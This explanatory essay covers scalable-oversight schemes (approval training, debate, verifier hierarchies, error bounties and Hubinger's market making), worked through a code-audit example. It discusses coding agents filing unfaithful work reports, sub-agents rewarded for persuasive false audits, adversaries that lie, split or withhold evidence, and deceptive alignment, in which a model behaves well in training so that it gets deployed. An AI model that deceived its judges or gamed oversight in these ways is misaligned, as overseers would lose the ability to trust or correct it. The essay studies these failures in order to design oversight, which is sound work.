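# Market making and error bounties as ways of checking AI answers

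## The problem of judging work one cannot check

Market making and error bounties use competition between AI systems to check an answer that the person relying on it could not have produced. In market making, one model forecasts what a judge will finally conclude, and a second model earns a reward for arguments that move the forecast. With an error bounty, someone publishes a result, and anyone who shows a mistake in it collects a payment. Both belong to scalable oversight, the study of how people, or weaker models they trust, can give useful feedback to more capable systems.

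How hard it is to judge work depends on the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a human can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image, and a model can learn these by imitation. They can't do others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but they can still tell a good performance from a bad one, so a model can learn from their ratings. Judging is harder still when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the human to notice. Someone then has to point out the flaw, and the human has to decide whether the objection is sound, since it may have a flaw of its own.

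### The code audit

A software company about to release a payments program might have an AI agent manage the release. The agent hands the security audit to a sub-agent, a second AI system that does one part of the job. The sub-agent reviews 40,000 lines of code and reports "no serious fault". A judge, either a person at the company or a small model that the company trusts, must then accept or reject the report, and the program ships if the judge accepts it. Neither judge could redo the audit, because it would take the person weeks they don't have and the small model isn't skilled enough.

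The conclusion is hard to check because it covers everything in the code. However many tests the code passes, it may still fail in a case nobody tried, such as an input that lets a customer withdraw the same money twice, and one such failure would refute the conclusion.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats this as a matter of verifiability, meaning how hard and costly it is to validate the outcome of a task. Mathematical proofs are easy to validate, but open-ended research is hard, so whoever delegates it needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive oversight. The paper also connects delegation between AI agents to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a person who hands over a task depends on someone whose motives may differ and who can withhold information. This problem can arise from a badly specified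 reward alone, even if the sub-agent has no hidden agenda.

According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), the software that coordinates such agents checks whether an agent followed the agreed protocol and reached a declared end state, but not whether its output is correct. In the audit, the managing agent would learn only that the sub-agent had finished.

So the judge mostly has to rely on the report, and reports by coding agents are often wrong about the work they describe. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found that 162 of the reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning a claim about the agent's own actions or results that is either false or stronger than the records support. The reports covered all sorts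 of programming work, so the figure is not an error rate for audits.

In one of their cases, an agent added code to set up a database and told the developer that the missing tables would now exist. But the new routine discarded every instruction it received, because each began with a comment. The developer found out by restarting the server and seeing the same errors, a kind of test that the judge of an audit cannot run.

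### What a reward for approval pays for

Suppose the company trains the sub-agent by rewarding it whenever the judge accepts its report. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, works on the same principle. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. The reward can depend only on what the judge sees, so, as Yang and colleagues put it, an evaluator that credits stated success may reward the report rather than the work. A thorough audit that found nothing and a hurried audit written up as thorough may produce the same report. The judge would then approve both, and training would not favour the thorough one.

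Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, turn this into a quantity. They model approval training as one persuader facing one judge. The agent argues for an answer, the judge states a probability that the answer is right, and that probability fixes the agent's score. The incentive to be truthful is then the score for arguing the true answer minus the score for arguing the false one:

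$$\text{incentive for truth} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing an agent argue for it. The two need not add up to one, because they come from separate hearings. In the example, $p_{\text{true}}$ is 0.8 and $p_{\text{false}}$ is 0.6, so a lying agent is fairly convincing but an honest one is more convincing. The difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities is about 0.29, so an agent does better by being honest.

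The incentive can also favour a false report. Suppose the payments program has a real fault, buried in the rounding of currency conversions. If the sub-agent reports it, the explanation takes ten technical pages and leaves the judge 60% sure that the report is right. If the sub-agent instead reports "no serious fault" above tidy tables of passed tests, the judge is 90% sure. The incentive to report the fault is $\log 0.6 - \log 0.9 \approx -0.41$, so training on approval pushes the sub-agent towards the false report. A judge who could follow the code might give the false report only a 5% chance of being right, which would change the incentive to about $+2.5$.

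When the code is sound, the correct report and the persuasive report can be the same, and approval training does no harm. But approval training rewards persuasion even when the code is flawed. Letting the judge question the sub-agent changes the conversation but adds no new party. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) uses the term "consultancy" for this arrangement, in which a single adviser argues for one of two options. The remedies below all add at least one more party.

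### Four remedies

Irving and colleagues proposed two-player debate, in which two models see the question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks a winner, which receives the reward. In the audit, one model defends the answer "no serious fault" and the other asserts that the conversion routine loses money. The defender replies that a later check catches the loss, and the opponent quotes the line that restricts this check to large transfers. The judge reads only the few lines on which the models still disagree instead of all 40,000.

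A verifier hierarchy is a chain of checkers that the company fixes in advance, each reviewing the level below. Tomašev and colleagues describe one that follows a chain of delegation from A to B to C. B checks C's work and obtains proof of it. A checks B's own work and whether B verified C's properly. Each level is paid when the level above approves its work. For the audit, a reviewer model would examine the sub-agent's findings, a senior reviewer would examine that review, and the judge would make the final decision. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies a related chain ordered by ability, in which a trusted weak model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model.

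Market making, which Hubinger (2020) proposed in *AI safety via market making*, trains a predictor and an adversary. Over several rounds of training, the predictor forecasts the judge's verdict and the adversary produces arguments to shift that forecast. If the predictor gives an 85% chance that the judge will believe "no serious fault", and an argument about the conversion routine lowers it to 30%, the adversary earns a reward for the drop. The judge decides after hearing all the arguments, and the predictor earns a reward for forecasting that verdict well. The name comes from finance, because the predictor resembles a dealer who posts a price and the adversary resembles a trader who profits from moving it. After training, the developers discard the adversary and keep the predictor, so the company would ask the predictor to forecast what the judge would think after hearing the arguments.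 The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) classes the scheme as a variant of debate.

In an open challenge with a bounty, work can begin before there is an opponent. The sub-agent, here the worker, publishes its report, and any agent that finds a fault can challenge it. For example, a challenger might submit an input that withdraws the same money twice. The judge rules on that input, and if it upholds the challenge, the challenger collects the bounty. If nobody objects in time, the report stands, the worker keeps its fee, and the judge never has to rule. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a protocol of this kind, with deposits at stake, and apply it to audits of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Tomašev and colleagues describe a narrower form in which only the party that delegated the task may object.

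### Equilibrium, zero-sum games and scoring rules

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025), a study of market making, describes the scheme's aim as "an equilibrium of incentives rather than a contest of persuasion". "Equilibrium" is a term from game theory, the study of situations where each player's best choice depends on what the others do.

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. A debate over the audit is zero-sum because, when the judge sides with the model that alleges a fault, the model defending the report loses exactly as much as its opponent gains. A bounty that the company pays from its own funds is not zero-sum, since the challenger's gain need not be taken from the worker.

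A Nash equilibrium (or just "equilibrium") is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own. It is pure if each player has one fixed strategy. Suppose both debaters know of the rounding fault and the judge will recognise it once someone points it out. Then it is a pure equilibrium for both debaters to report the fault, because a debater that switched to "no serious fault" would lose.

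In a mixed equilibrium, at least one player randomises. Suppose the sub-agent chooses between a careful audit and a skim, and a challenger chooses whether to re-test the code. Assume that a re-test always finds a fault after a skim and never after a careful audit. If the challenger always re-tests, the sub-agent is always careful, so re-testing earns nothing and the challenger stops. The sub-agent then skims, which makes re-testing profitable again, so no pair of fixed strategies is stable.

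Suppose that taking care lowers the sub-agent's payoff by 2 and running a re-test lowers the challenger's by 1. If a re-test exposes a fault, the sub-agent loses 10 and the challenger gains 10. When the challenger re-tests one report in five, a sub-agent that skims expects to lose $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, the same amount it would lose by taking care. When the sub-agent skims one audit in ten, the challenger expects to gain $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ from a re-test, the same amount it loses by running one. At these rates, neither side can do better by changing only its own rate.

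A proper scoring rule is a payment for forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its real belief. The logarithmic score is one: a forecaster who reports probability $x$ receives $\log x$ if the event happens and $\log(1-x)$ if it does not. Suppose the predictor believes there is a 70% chance that the judge will accept the audit. Its expected score is

$$0.7\log x + 0.3\log(1-x),$$

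which reaches its maximum of about $-0.61$ at $x = 0.7$. Reporting 90% instead would bring the expectation down to about $-0.76$. A payment equal to the probability placed on the actual outcome looks just as reasonable, but it is not proper. Its expected value is $0.3 + 0.4x$, so the predictor would do best to claim certainty.

The other common choice is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer it in practice because the logarithmic penalty becomes infinite when a forecaster gives probability zero to something that then happens.

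Every scoring rule needs an outcome to score against. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, note that such rules can price information when the truth eventually becomes available, as with a well-defined event in a prediction market. When it does not, a human buyer or evaluator has to set the price. Market making applies a scoring rule in this second case by using the judge's verdict as the outcome. The predictor in the audit therefore forecasts what the judge will conclude about the code, and its score never depends directly on whether the code has a fault.

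### Two questions to ask of each scheme

One question is what behaviour the incentives eventually produce. In the audit, repeated training or payment might lead the sub-agent to examine the code or to polish its reports, and people might stop looking for faults once most reports are clean. Knowing that the judge is usually right today does not tell us which will happen. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the agent chooses any answer it likes and the judge always believes it. If the agent happened to be truthful, the judge would have an excellent record even though the protocol provides no oversight.

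The judge can still be wrong after the agents' behaviour has settled into an equilibrium. If the judge accepts any report with enough tables in it, a sub-agent that always supplies the tables has no reason to change, even when the payments program ships with its rounding fault. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) examines the circumstances under which debate tracks the truth.

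## How the predictor and the adversary are trained

In its simplest form, market making answers only yes-or-no questions. For the audit, the company could ask whether the payments program contains a serious fault. Hubinger's post *AI safety via market making* calls the predictor M, the adversary Adv and the judge H, for "human". He expects developers to build M and Adv by fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a narrower job.

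### One question from start to finish

Training runs the following routine on one question after another. The letter $t$ counts the rounds.

1. The predictor reads the question and every argument written so far (in the first round there are none). It forecasts the probability that the judge will end up giving to "yes". Call this forecast $p_t$.
2. The adversary writes an argument $x_t$, meant to move the forecast as far as possible, up or down.
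3. The predictor reads the new argument as well and makes a fresh forecast, $p_{t+1}$.
4. The adversary writes again, and the two models carry on until the forecast stops moving or they run out of rounds.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a verdict $p^*$, the judge's own probability that the answer is "yes".
6. The developers compute a loss for each model in each round. A loss is a penalty, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller.

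Hubinger originally gave the adversary in step 2 only the latest forecast, but he later revised the procedure to let it ask the predictor any question. For instance, it could ask how a draft argument would change the forecast, or quote the predictor's answer to a smaller question as evidence for the judge.

The stopping rule in step 4 affects what the predictor learns. If the developers always stop after six rounds, the predictor learns to forecast what the judge thinks after six rounds. One commenter on the post pointed out that on a hard question the judge's opinion at that point could be close to random, because while it is still changing it depends heavily on the judge's background beliefs and psychology. Hubinger replied that he meant the other rule, in which the models continue until the forecast settles.

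### The two losses

The predictor's loss in round $t$ is the cross-entropy between its forecast and the verdict:

$$L_{M,t} = -p^*\log p_t - (1-p^*)\log(1-p_t)$$

This loss is the negative logarithmic score, applied to a verdict that is itself a probability. The predictor minimizes its expected loss by reporting the average of the possible verdicts, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

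The adversary's loss is minus the size of the change that its argument produces:

$$L_{\text{Adv},t} = -\left|p_{t+1}-p_t\right|$$

A large change in the prediction therefore means a low loss, so we can treat the change as the adversary's reward. Because the reward uses the absolute value, a fall counts as much as an equal rise. The adversary isn't assigned a side, so it may argue for "yes" in one round and for "no" in the next.

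The last argument needs separate treatment because no forecast follows it. The developers can compare the last forecast with the judge's verdict, or they can run the predictor one more time. The extra run suits training methods that calculate how a small change in an argument would alter the reward, because they can do this calculation through a neural network but not through a person.

Suppose the predictor in the audit starts by forecasting a 0.20 probability that the program has a serious fault. The adversary writes three arguments, the predictor makes one forecast after each, and the judge reads all three and settles on 0.40.

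| What the predictor has read | Forecast | Predictor's loss | Adversary's reward for the newest argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.20 | 0.78 | none yet |
| "Currency conversions round in the customer's favour, so repeated conversions make money." | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| "A nightly check finds these gains and reverses them." | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| "The check skips a few old accounts." | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

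The predictor's loss never gets near zero, even though its last forecast matches the verdict exactly. With a verdict of 0.40, the lowest possible loss is about 0.67, because the judge is still uncertain. The predictor can reduce only the excess over that minimum, which is about 0.10 for the first forecast and 0.19 for the second, the worst of the four. The predictor changed its forecast too much in response to the rounding argument, and training will teach it to react less next time.

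The table also shows that both models benefit when an argument corrects a bad forecast, so their game is not zero-sum. The argument about the nightly check earned the adversary 0.35 and lowered the predictor's loss from 0.87 to 0.68.

### What the company keeps

Hubinger thinks the discarded adversary would be of little use after training anyway. Its objective is unstable because the predictor keeps incorporating the adversary's output into its predictions.

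After training, the company gives the predictor each new question without any arguments. The predictor faced the same situation in round one of every training question, so the loss on its first forecast matters most for its later use. In the example, the first forecast was 0.20 and the verdict was 0.40. A better predictor would have forecast 0.40 straight away, by working out from the code and the question what the adversary would find and what the judge would make of it. The judge has to read arguments during training but, if all goes well, won't need to read any afterwards.

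It is less clear what the predictor does with a question that would take the judge much longer to settle than any question in its training. A commenter gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people have argued about for centuries since and are still partly confused about. Hubinger answered that he couldn't really say, because it depends on unknown facts about neural networks. He guessed that simply scaling up current methods would produce a deceptive model. If the model wasn't deceptive, he expected it to pursue some odd proxy instead of the judge's settled view. He proposed market making as a good training target, but did not claim to know how to make a model adopt it.

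### Why a rebuttable argument earns nothing

The adversary's reward depends on the predictor's forecast of the judge's final opinion, not on the judge's current opinion. This makes a large difference once the predictor is accurate.

If the predictor has seen many audits in which someone alleges a rounding fault and someone else then points to a nightly check, it expects the second argument as soon as it reads the first. The rounding argument would still alarm the judge for a while, but the predictor forecasts the judge's view at the end of the discussion, so its forecast stays at 0.40. The adversary therefore earns nothing for the same argument that earned it 0.50 earlier in training.

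A well-calibrated predictor's forecast already averages over everything it predicts might come next. If it expected its next forecast to be higher, it should have raised the current one. An argument can therefore change the forecast only if it contains something the predictor didn't anticipate, and a misleading argument with a well-known rebuttal doesn't.

A commenter tested this with an example in which the judge has to find the total of 100 numbers and can't add them all. The adversary's argument is that it picked two at random and got 20 and 30, so the total should be about 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest numbers, and the real total is about 1,000. The commenter argued that the adversary has an incentive to make this claim if it sways the judge even slightly. Hubinger accepted that the claim might convince the judge for a time, but replied that the adversary eventually stops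 gaining from it as long as some other argument undoes the effect.

For this to work, a rebuttal has to exist, and the judge has to hear it and find it convincing. The commenter objected that the rebuttal must also fit into the space allowed, and exposing a bad argument can take far longer than making one. Hubinger answered that the adversary can ask the predictor whether the judge should believe argument X, get the answer "no", and give the judge that one line instead of the full rebuttal. The reply was that the judge would then be trusting the predictor on something the judge cannot verify. Early in training, many of the predictor's answers are wrong, and the adversary could quote a wrong one just as easily as a right one.

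Another commenter described an argument that persuades the judge to take an extreme view and read nothing further. A rebuttal wouldn't help, because the judge would never read it. The predictor would correctly forecast the extreme verdict and its forecast would stop changing, so the stopping rule would end the process as if the question were settled. The commenter noted that debate seems to have the same problem.

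### The market behind the method

The losses come from an analogy with prediction markets, where people trade shares in the outcome of a future event. A "yes" share pays \$1 if the event happens, and a "no" share pays \$1 if it doesn't. If a "yes" share costs $p$ dollars and the market has no gap between buying and selling prices, a "no" share costs $1-p$ dollars.

Suppose a trader can do something that changes the real probability of the event from $p$ to $q$, and the trader's budget is too small to affect the price. If $q$ is above $p$, the trader should buy "yes" before acting. Each dollar buys $1/p$ shares, and each share is now worth $q$ on average. The expected profit per dollar is

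$$\frac{q}{p}-1=\frac{q-p}{p}.$$

If $q$ is below $p$, the trader should buy "no". Each dollar buys $1/(1-p)$ shares, each worth $1-q$ on average, and the expected profit per dollar is

$$\frac{1-q}{1-p}-1=\frac{p-q}{1-p}.$$

At a price of 0.20, an action that raises the probability to 0.70 earns a profit of \$2.50 per dollar. In both directions the profit grows with the distance between $p$ and $q$, which is why Hubinger rewards the adversary by distance. The reward doesn't match the profit exactly, because at the same price, raising the probability by 0.10 earns 50 cents per dollar and lowering it by 0.10 earns only 12.5 cents. The adversary's loss ignores this asymmetry and gives a reward of 0.10 in both cases.

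Suppose the price of "yes" is 0.20, but everyone knows that some trader could push the real probability to 0.70 and would profit by doing so. Other traders will buy "yes" until it costs about 0.70. Hubinger concludes that a stable price is approximately the probability after every possible manipulation, including those that nobody has carried out yet.

In market making, the event is the judge's final answer and the manipulations are arguments. A stable forecast should then match what the judge would think after hearing every argument that could make a difference. Hubinger calls this a sort of "reflective equilibrium", a philosophical term for the state in which further reflection no longer changes a person's beliefs. He admits that the analogy is imperfect because a training run has a limited number of rounds. But he argues that if the forecast has stopped changing, no single further argument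 should change it much, since the adversary would already have used that argument. This assumes that the adversary is good at finding arguments, and whether training ever brings the two models to a stable state is a separate question.

### Paying a liar for each change of mind

While working on the proposal, Hubinger found that it resembled an older one by Katja Grace, *How to buy a truth from a liar*. Grace imagines a buyer who wants the answer to a two-sided question, such as whether to follow some plan. A seller has a lot of evidence, and the buyer can check that each piece is genuine. But the seller chooses which pieces to show and can probably make a case for either answer. The buyer can't pay more for a true answer, because the buyer doesn't know which answer is true.

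Grace's solution is for the buyer to pay the seller each time the buyer changes their mind within an agreed period. Suppose the buyer first believes that a program is safe. The seller shows evidence of a fault, and the buyer switches to "unsafe". The seller then shows evidence of a safeguard, and the buyer switches back. If the seller also has proof that the safeguard fails, they can earn a third payment by showing it. More generally, a seller who leaves the buyer with the wrong conclusion is holding back evidence that would have earned one more payment. So the seller's most profitable strategy leaves the buyer with the right conclusion, although the buyer may not have seen all the evidence.

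The buyer doesn't have to be a perfect reasoner. According to Grace, the scheme only requires some probability that the full evidence would change the buyer's mind. It also seems to work for questions about what people ought to do, and the seller doesn't have to share or even understand the buyer's values.

A buyer could cheat by listening to everything, privately accepting it, and never announcing a change of mind, to avoid paying. Grace suggests tying the announced belief to a commitment. If the period ends while the buyer officially believes that the plan is bad, the buyer has to drop the plan. If no decision depends on the question, the buyer can commit to a bet instead. Market making doesn't have this problem, because the developers calculate the adversary's reward from the predictor's forecasts and nobody can save money by hiding a change of mind.

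Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, found a different problem with Grace's scheme. Hubinger reports that Christiano gave it up as untenable because a seller who plans ahead would split the information into ever smaller pieces to collect the most money.

The effect is easy to see if the payment is the absolute change in the buyer's belief, as in market making. Suppose the buyer starts at 0.5 and the full evidence supports 0.9. A seller who presents everything at once moves the belief by 0.4 and earns 0.4. A more patient seller first shows a selection that takes the buyer to 0.9, then a selection that takes the buyer down to 0.1, and finally the rest, which brings the buyer back to 0.9. This seller earns

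$$|0.9-0.5|+|0.1-0.9|+|0.9-0.1| = 0.4+0.8+0.8 = 2.0.$$

The buyer ends up with the same belief in both cases, but the patient seller earns five times as much. With the patient seller, the buyer also spends some time believing nearly the opposite of what the evidence supports, which is dangerous if the buyer has to make a decision during that time.

Under this payment, a seller earns more by splitting up the evidence when it points both ways, because pieces that would have cancelled out in a single statement each earn a payment. Splitting earns nothing extra when all the evidence points one way. A seller who moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 earns 0.1 four times, the same 0.4 as for a single move from 0.5 to 0.9. A fixed fee for every shift of opinion, however small, would make splitting profitable in this case too.

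A well-trained predictor gives market making some protection here. It forecasts the judge's final belief, so if the discussion will predictably end at 0.9, the forecast should not drop to 0.1 on the way. An adversary that plans ahead could still get round this by randomizing which evidence it releases and when. The predictor then can't forecast where the discussion will end, and every piece of evidence gives it new information.

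### What "myopic" has to mean

Hubinger answers Christiano's objection by requiring the adversary to be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only the reward for its current argument. Such an adversary gains nothing by saving evidence for later. To raise the forecast, it should immediately reveal all the evidence that would raise it.

Myopia limits how many times the adversary swings the belief, but the adversary can still be one-sided within a round. In the example above, suppose the favourable evidence alone would take the belief to 0.95. The adversary presents all of it and earns 0.45. In the next round it presents the unfavourable evidence, which brings the belief down to 0.90 and earns 0.05. The total is 0.50, slightly more than the 0.4 for a single balanced statement, but the adversary then has no evidence left to move the belief again.

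Defining a myopic adversary as one that maximizes only its present reward is too loose. Suppose the adversary randomly gives no argument, so that the predictor can't rely on hearing any particular one. The predictor adapts during training, and any argument that does appear is then unexpected. The adversary now earns more reward at every step, so even one that optimizes each step separately might adopt this policy. When a commenter raised a case of this kind, Hubinger replied that he would not call such an adversary myopic. By his definition, a myopic adversary treats the predictor as fixed and picks the argument with the highest immediate reward, ignoring how its own policy has shaped the predictor. He compared this to causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what the act itself causes.

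How to train such a model is an open problem. Hubinger suggested starting with a reinforcement learning method that rewards each step separately. He said this only removes incentives against myopia and doesn't guarantee that the model will be myopic. Developers would need some further constraint on training to guarantee that, and he said it was still "pretty unknown" whether the constraints he suggested would work.

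### One step or one episode

In market making, a step is one argument, and an episode is the whole exchange on one question, from the first forecast to the verdict. A model is per-step myopic if it optimizes only the reward for its current argument, and per-episode myopic if it optimizes all reward up to the verdict on the current question but none after it.

Two-player debate needs per-episode myopia, which means that a debater should plan ahead within a debate but not care about other debates. It has to plan ahead because a good opening statement prepares the reply to an objection that the opponent hasn't made yet. But a debater that wanted to do well across all debates, including those after its release, might behave well in training so that the developers deploy it, and then pursue other aims, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Hubinger points out that the same danger exists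 in ordinary reinforcement learning, so he doesn't count the need for myopia against market making in particular, and calls it "more of a feature than a bug".

Hubinger's reason is that per-step myopia should be easier to check. A debater normally plans several moves ahead, so an inspector who finds such planning in its inner workings still has to establish whether the plan stops at the end of the debate or goes past it. Hubinger thinks this would be very difficult. A per-step myopic adversary shouldn't plan across steps at all, so finding any such plan is enough to show that something has gone wrong.

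This argument is plausible, but it concerns inspection tools that Hubinger did not have and so could not test. It is also weaker if writing a single argument takes a lot of planning. An adversary that searches 40,000 lines of code, compares several possible attacks and writes up the best one has done a lot of multi-step work within one step. The inspector would have to distinguish that work from planning for the next round, so some of the difficulty about boundaries returns.

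The predictor has to be myopic as well, because its forecasts can influence the verdict they are about. In market making the adversary sees each forecast and writes its argument in response, and the judge reads the argument. A predictor could therefore lower its loss by choosing forecasts that steer the discussion towards a verdict that is easy to predict. Its loss can't fall below about 0.67 when the verdict is 0.40, but it can fall to about 0.20 when the verdict is 0.95. Hubinger wants a predictor that doesn't steer the discussion in this way and forecasts as if its own answer had no effect on events.

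### Written answers

A bare "yes" or "no" is of limited use, especially since the predictor will sometimes be wrong and gives no explanation. The company would probably prefer to ask what the program's most serious fault is. Hubinger extends the procedure to such questions by having the predictor assign a probability to every text the judge might end up writing. Language models are suited to this because they produce text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word.

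The rounds then proceed as before. At the start, the predictor might give 60% to "there is none", 30% to the rounding fault and the rest to other answers. After an argument about the conversion routine, it might move most of its probability to the rounding fault. The adversary's reward now depends on how badly the old distribution predicts the new one, instead of on the distance between two numbers. The predictor's loss depends on how well its distribution predicts the judge's final answer. After training, the company can have the predictor generate an answer, which should be a sample of what the judge might say after hearing all the arguments.

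### Catching the adversary in a lie

The adversary may also lie, for example by claiming to have run a test that withdrew the same money twice, and the judge cannot run the test to check. To deal with this, Hubinger borrows cross-examination from work on debate. Each argument comes with a copy of the adversary saved when it wrote that argument. In later rounds, the adversary can question this copy or inspect its internal workings with transparency tools, which are methods for finding out what a neural network is computing.

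Suppose the false claim about the test moves the forecast from 0.20 to 0.70. In the next round, the adversary asks the snapshot twice which account it used and gets two different answers. It shows both answers to the judge, who should then disregard the claim. The forecast falls back to 0.20, and the adversary earns 0.50 for exposing the claim. After enough cases like this, the predictor learns that such claims don't affect the judge's final verdict and stops reacting to them, so the adversary no longer earns anything by lying.

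Myopia matters here too, because the same model tells the lie and exposes it. An adversary that maximized its total reward over several rounds could earn 0.50 by planting a false claim and another 0.50 by refuting it. An adversary that maximizes only its current reward gains nothing by planting a lie to refute later, though it will still lie whenever the lie would fool the predictor. The method also depends on the snapshot exposing its own lies. Hubinger writes that the adversary learns not to lie in any way that "will be caught", and he hopes that this covers every way of lying.

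### The predictor as overseer

Cross-examination does nothing about deception by the predictor, which is the model the company will go on using. Hubinger therefore adds an oversight term to the predictor's loss. During training, the judge also answers questions about the predictor, with the predictor's help, such as whether it is still behaving myopically. The answer raises or lowers the loss. Hubinger adds a similar term to the adversary's loss, and the predictor again helps the judge.

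Oversight should improve as training goes on. As the predictor gets better at forecasting what the judge would conclude after careful thought, it becomes more useful for deciding whether a model is safe. This requires many training questions about oversight, since a predictor trained only on code audits may judge other models poorly.

For the adversary, this means the overseer is a separate model. Hubinger considers that an advantage, although he notes that debate could also be given an overseer and that developers now have to train two models safely. For the predictor, the arrangement is circular, because a predictor that is already deceptive could falsely predict that the judge would find nothing wrong after careful thought. Hubinger plans to penalise non-myopic behaviour as soon as it appears, before the predictor has become deceptive, so the plan depends heavily on the judge being able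 to recognise that behaviour early enough.

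## Where the training settles, and whether the answer is true

Hubinger hopes training ends with a predictor that takes a question and immediately predicts what the judge would think after hearing every relevant argument. In the audit, its first forecast would be 0.40. The adversary could then bring up the rounding fault, the nightly check and the old accounts in any order, but the forecast wouldn't move and the adversary would earn nothing.

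This works only if such a stable point exists, training reaches it, and the judge's opinion there is true.

### When some argument can dislodge every answer

Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who raised the example of the 100 numbers, doubted in the comments on *AI safety via market making* that a stable point always exists. If the adversary can say something that leads the judge away from any answer, including the true one, there is no pure equilibrium. Each time the predictor learns to forecast the verdict, the adversary does better by switching to another argument. Shah added that the stable point might have to be a mixture of policies, in which case the predictor gives the true answer only some of the time.

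For example, suppose there is only one round, and the adversary can make either argument A, which would leave the judge at 0.9, or argument B, which would leave the judge at 0.1. The predictor states its forecast $p$ before the adversary argues, and the adversary's reward is the distance between $p$ and the judge's verdict.

If the adversary always uses A, the best forecast is 0.9. But against that forecast A earns nothing and B earns 0.8, so the adversary switches to B. The predictor then learns to say 0.1, which makes A worth 0.8. The adversary is willing to mix the two arguments only if they earn the same amount:

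$$0.9-p = p-0.1, \quad\text{so}\quad p=0.5.$$

The predictor does best by reporting the average verdict. If the adversary uses argument A with probability $a$, that average is $0.1+0.8a$, which equals 0.5 only when $a = 0.5$. So in the only equilibrium, the adversary uses each argument half the time, the predictor predicts 0.5, and the adversary earns 0.4 on every question.

This calculation ignores the truth, so the predictor gives 0.5 whether or not the program has a serious fault. More generally, the forecast is halfway between the highest and lowest verdicts that the adversary can bring about. If a true argument moves the judge to 0.99 and the best misleading argument moves the judge to 0.61, the predictor gives 0.80, which is at least on the correct side of 0.5. The quality of the answer therefore depends on how far a misleading argument can move the judge.

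In the case of A and B, training could appear to have succeeded. Suppose each training step moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the latest verdict, and the adversary always picks the argument that earns the higher reward. Starting from 0.9, the forecast falls to 0.48 in seven steps and then alternates between about 0.52 and 0.48. The developers would see a nearly constant forecast but learn nothing from it about the code.

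Hubinger argues that a rebuttal normally exists, so a judge who hears both A and B will settle on a definite view. The single round leaves no room for a rebuttal. With more rounds, this defence is reasonable for many questions, but Shah's objection still holds wherever the arguments don't fit into the exchange or the judge never runs out of reasons to change their mind.

### The coin example

Shah used another example to ask whether training would reach the truth. Someone flips $N$ coins, and the question is how many came up heads. The predictor and the adversary can see all the coins, but the judge can look at only one at a time. The judge counts every unseen coin as half a head:

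$$\text{judge's answer} = \text{heads seen} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\text{coins not seen}.$$

This is a sensible estimate if the adversary picks the coins it reveals at random. Each revealed coin then shifts the count by 0.5, up for heads and down for tails.

Suppose there are 1,000 coins, half of them heads, and the adversary has ten arguments, each of which reveals one coin chosen at random. The predictor knows the real count but can't know which coins the judge will see. The first coin moves its forecast by

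$$0.5\times\frac{990}{999}\approx 0.495.$$

The change is slightly less than 0.5 because revealing a head leaves fewer heads for the next nine draws. With more coins, it gets closer to 0.5. The adversary therefore earns about 0.5 in every round, but it would earn nothing if the predictor reported the true count from the start and never changed its prediction. Shah concluded that training would not settle on that truthful predictor.

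The judge's limits also mean that a predictor can forecast the judge perfectly and still be wrong about the coins. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 coins are heads. After seeing ten coins, the judge can only give an answer between 495 and 505, and the average is 501 if the coins are drawn at random. A predictor that forecasts this average is off from the true count by 99.

The adversary also has a reason to stop drawing at random. With 600 heads, revealing a tail earns it about 0.6 and revealing a head earns about 0.4, because the predictor expects tails less. By the same reasoning as for A and B, the adversary reveals heads and tails equally often at equilibrium, so the predictor starts at 500 whether the real count is 600 or 400.

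Shah noted that a judge with a cleverer strategy could avoid the problem in this example, but he didn't think it reasonable to assume that judges would find such a strategy for every question.

If there is room to reveal every coin, the judge can learn the exact count. Shah was less sure about this case, but he suspected the adversary would learn to sometimes say nothing. A small calculation supports him. Suppose one coin and one round remain, and the coin is a head. If the adversary always reveals it, the predictor counts it as a full head. The adversary can then earn 0.5 by staying silent, because the judge counts an unrevealed coin as half a head. At equilibrium, the adversary reveals the coin half the time, the predictor counts it as 0.75, and the adversary earns 0.25 whether or not it reveals the coin.

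### Training a myopic adversary

Hubinger addressed the problem of random silence with his strict definition of myopia, under which the adversary treats the predictor as fixed. If the predictor reports the true count regardless of the adversary's output, the adversary scores zero whether or not it stays silent.

This answers part of the objection. In an early round, a predictor that expects to see a coin later has no reason to change its forecast when the adversary withholds it, so an adversary that treats the predictor as fixed gains nothing by waiting. But in the last round, the adversary earns 0.5 by staying silent, even with the predictor held fixed. The same is true of switching from A to B when the forecast is 0.9. A causally myopic adversary would make both choices, so this kind of myopia doesn't create a pure equilibrium where there was none.

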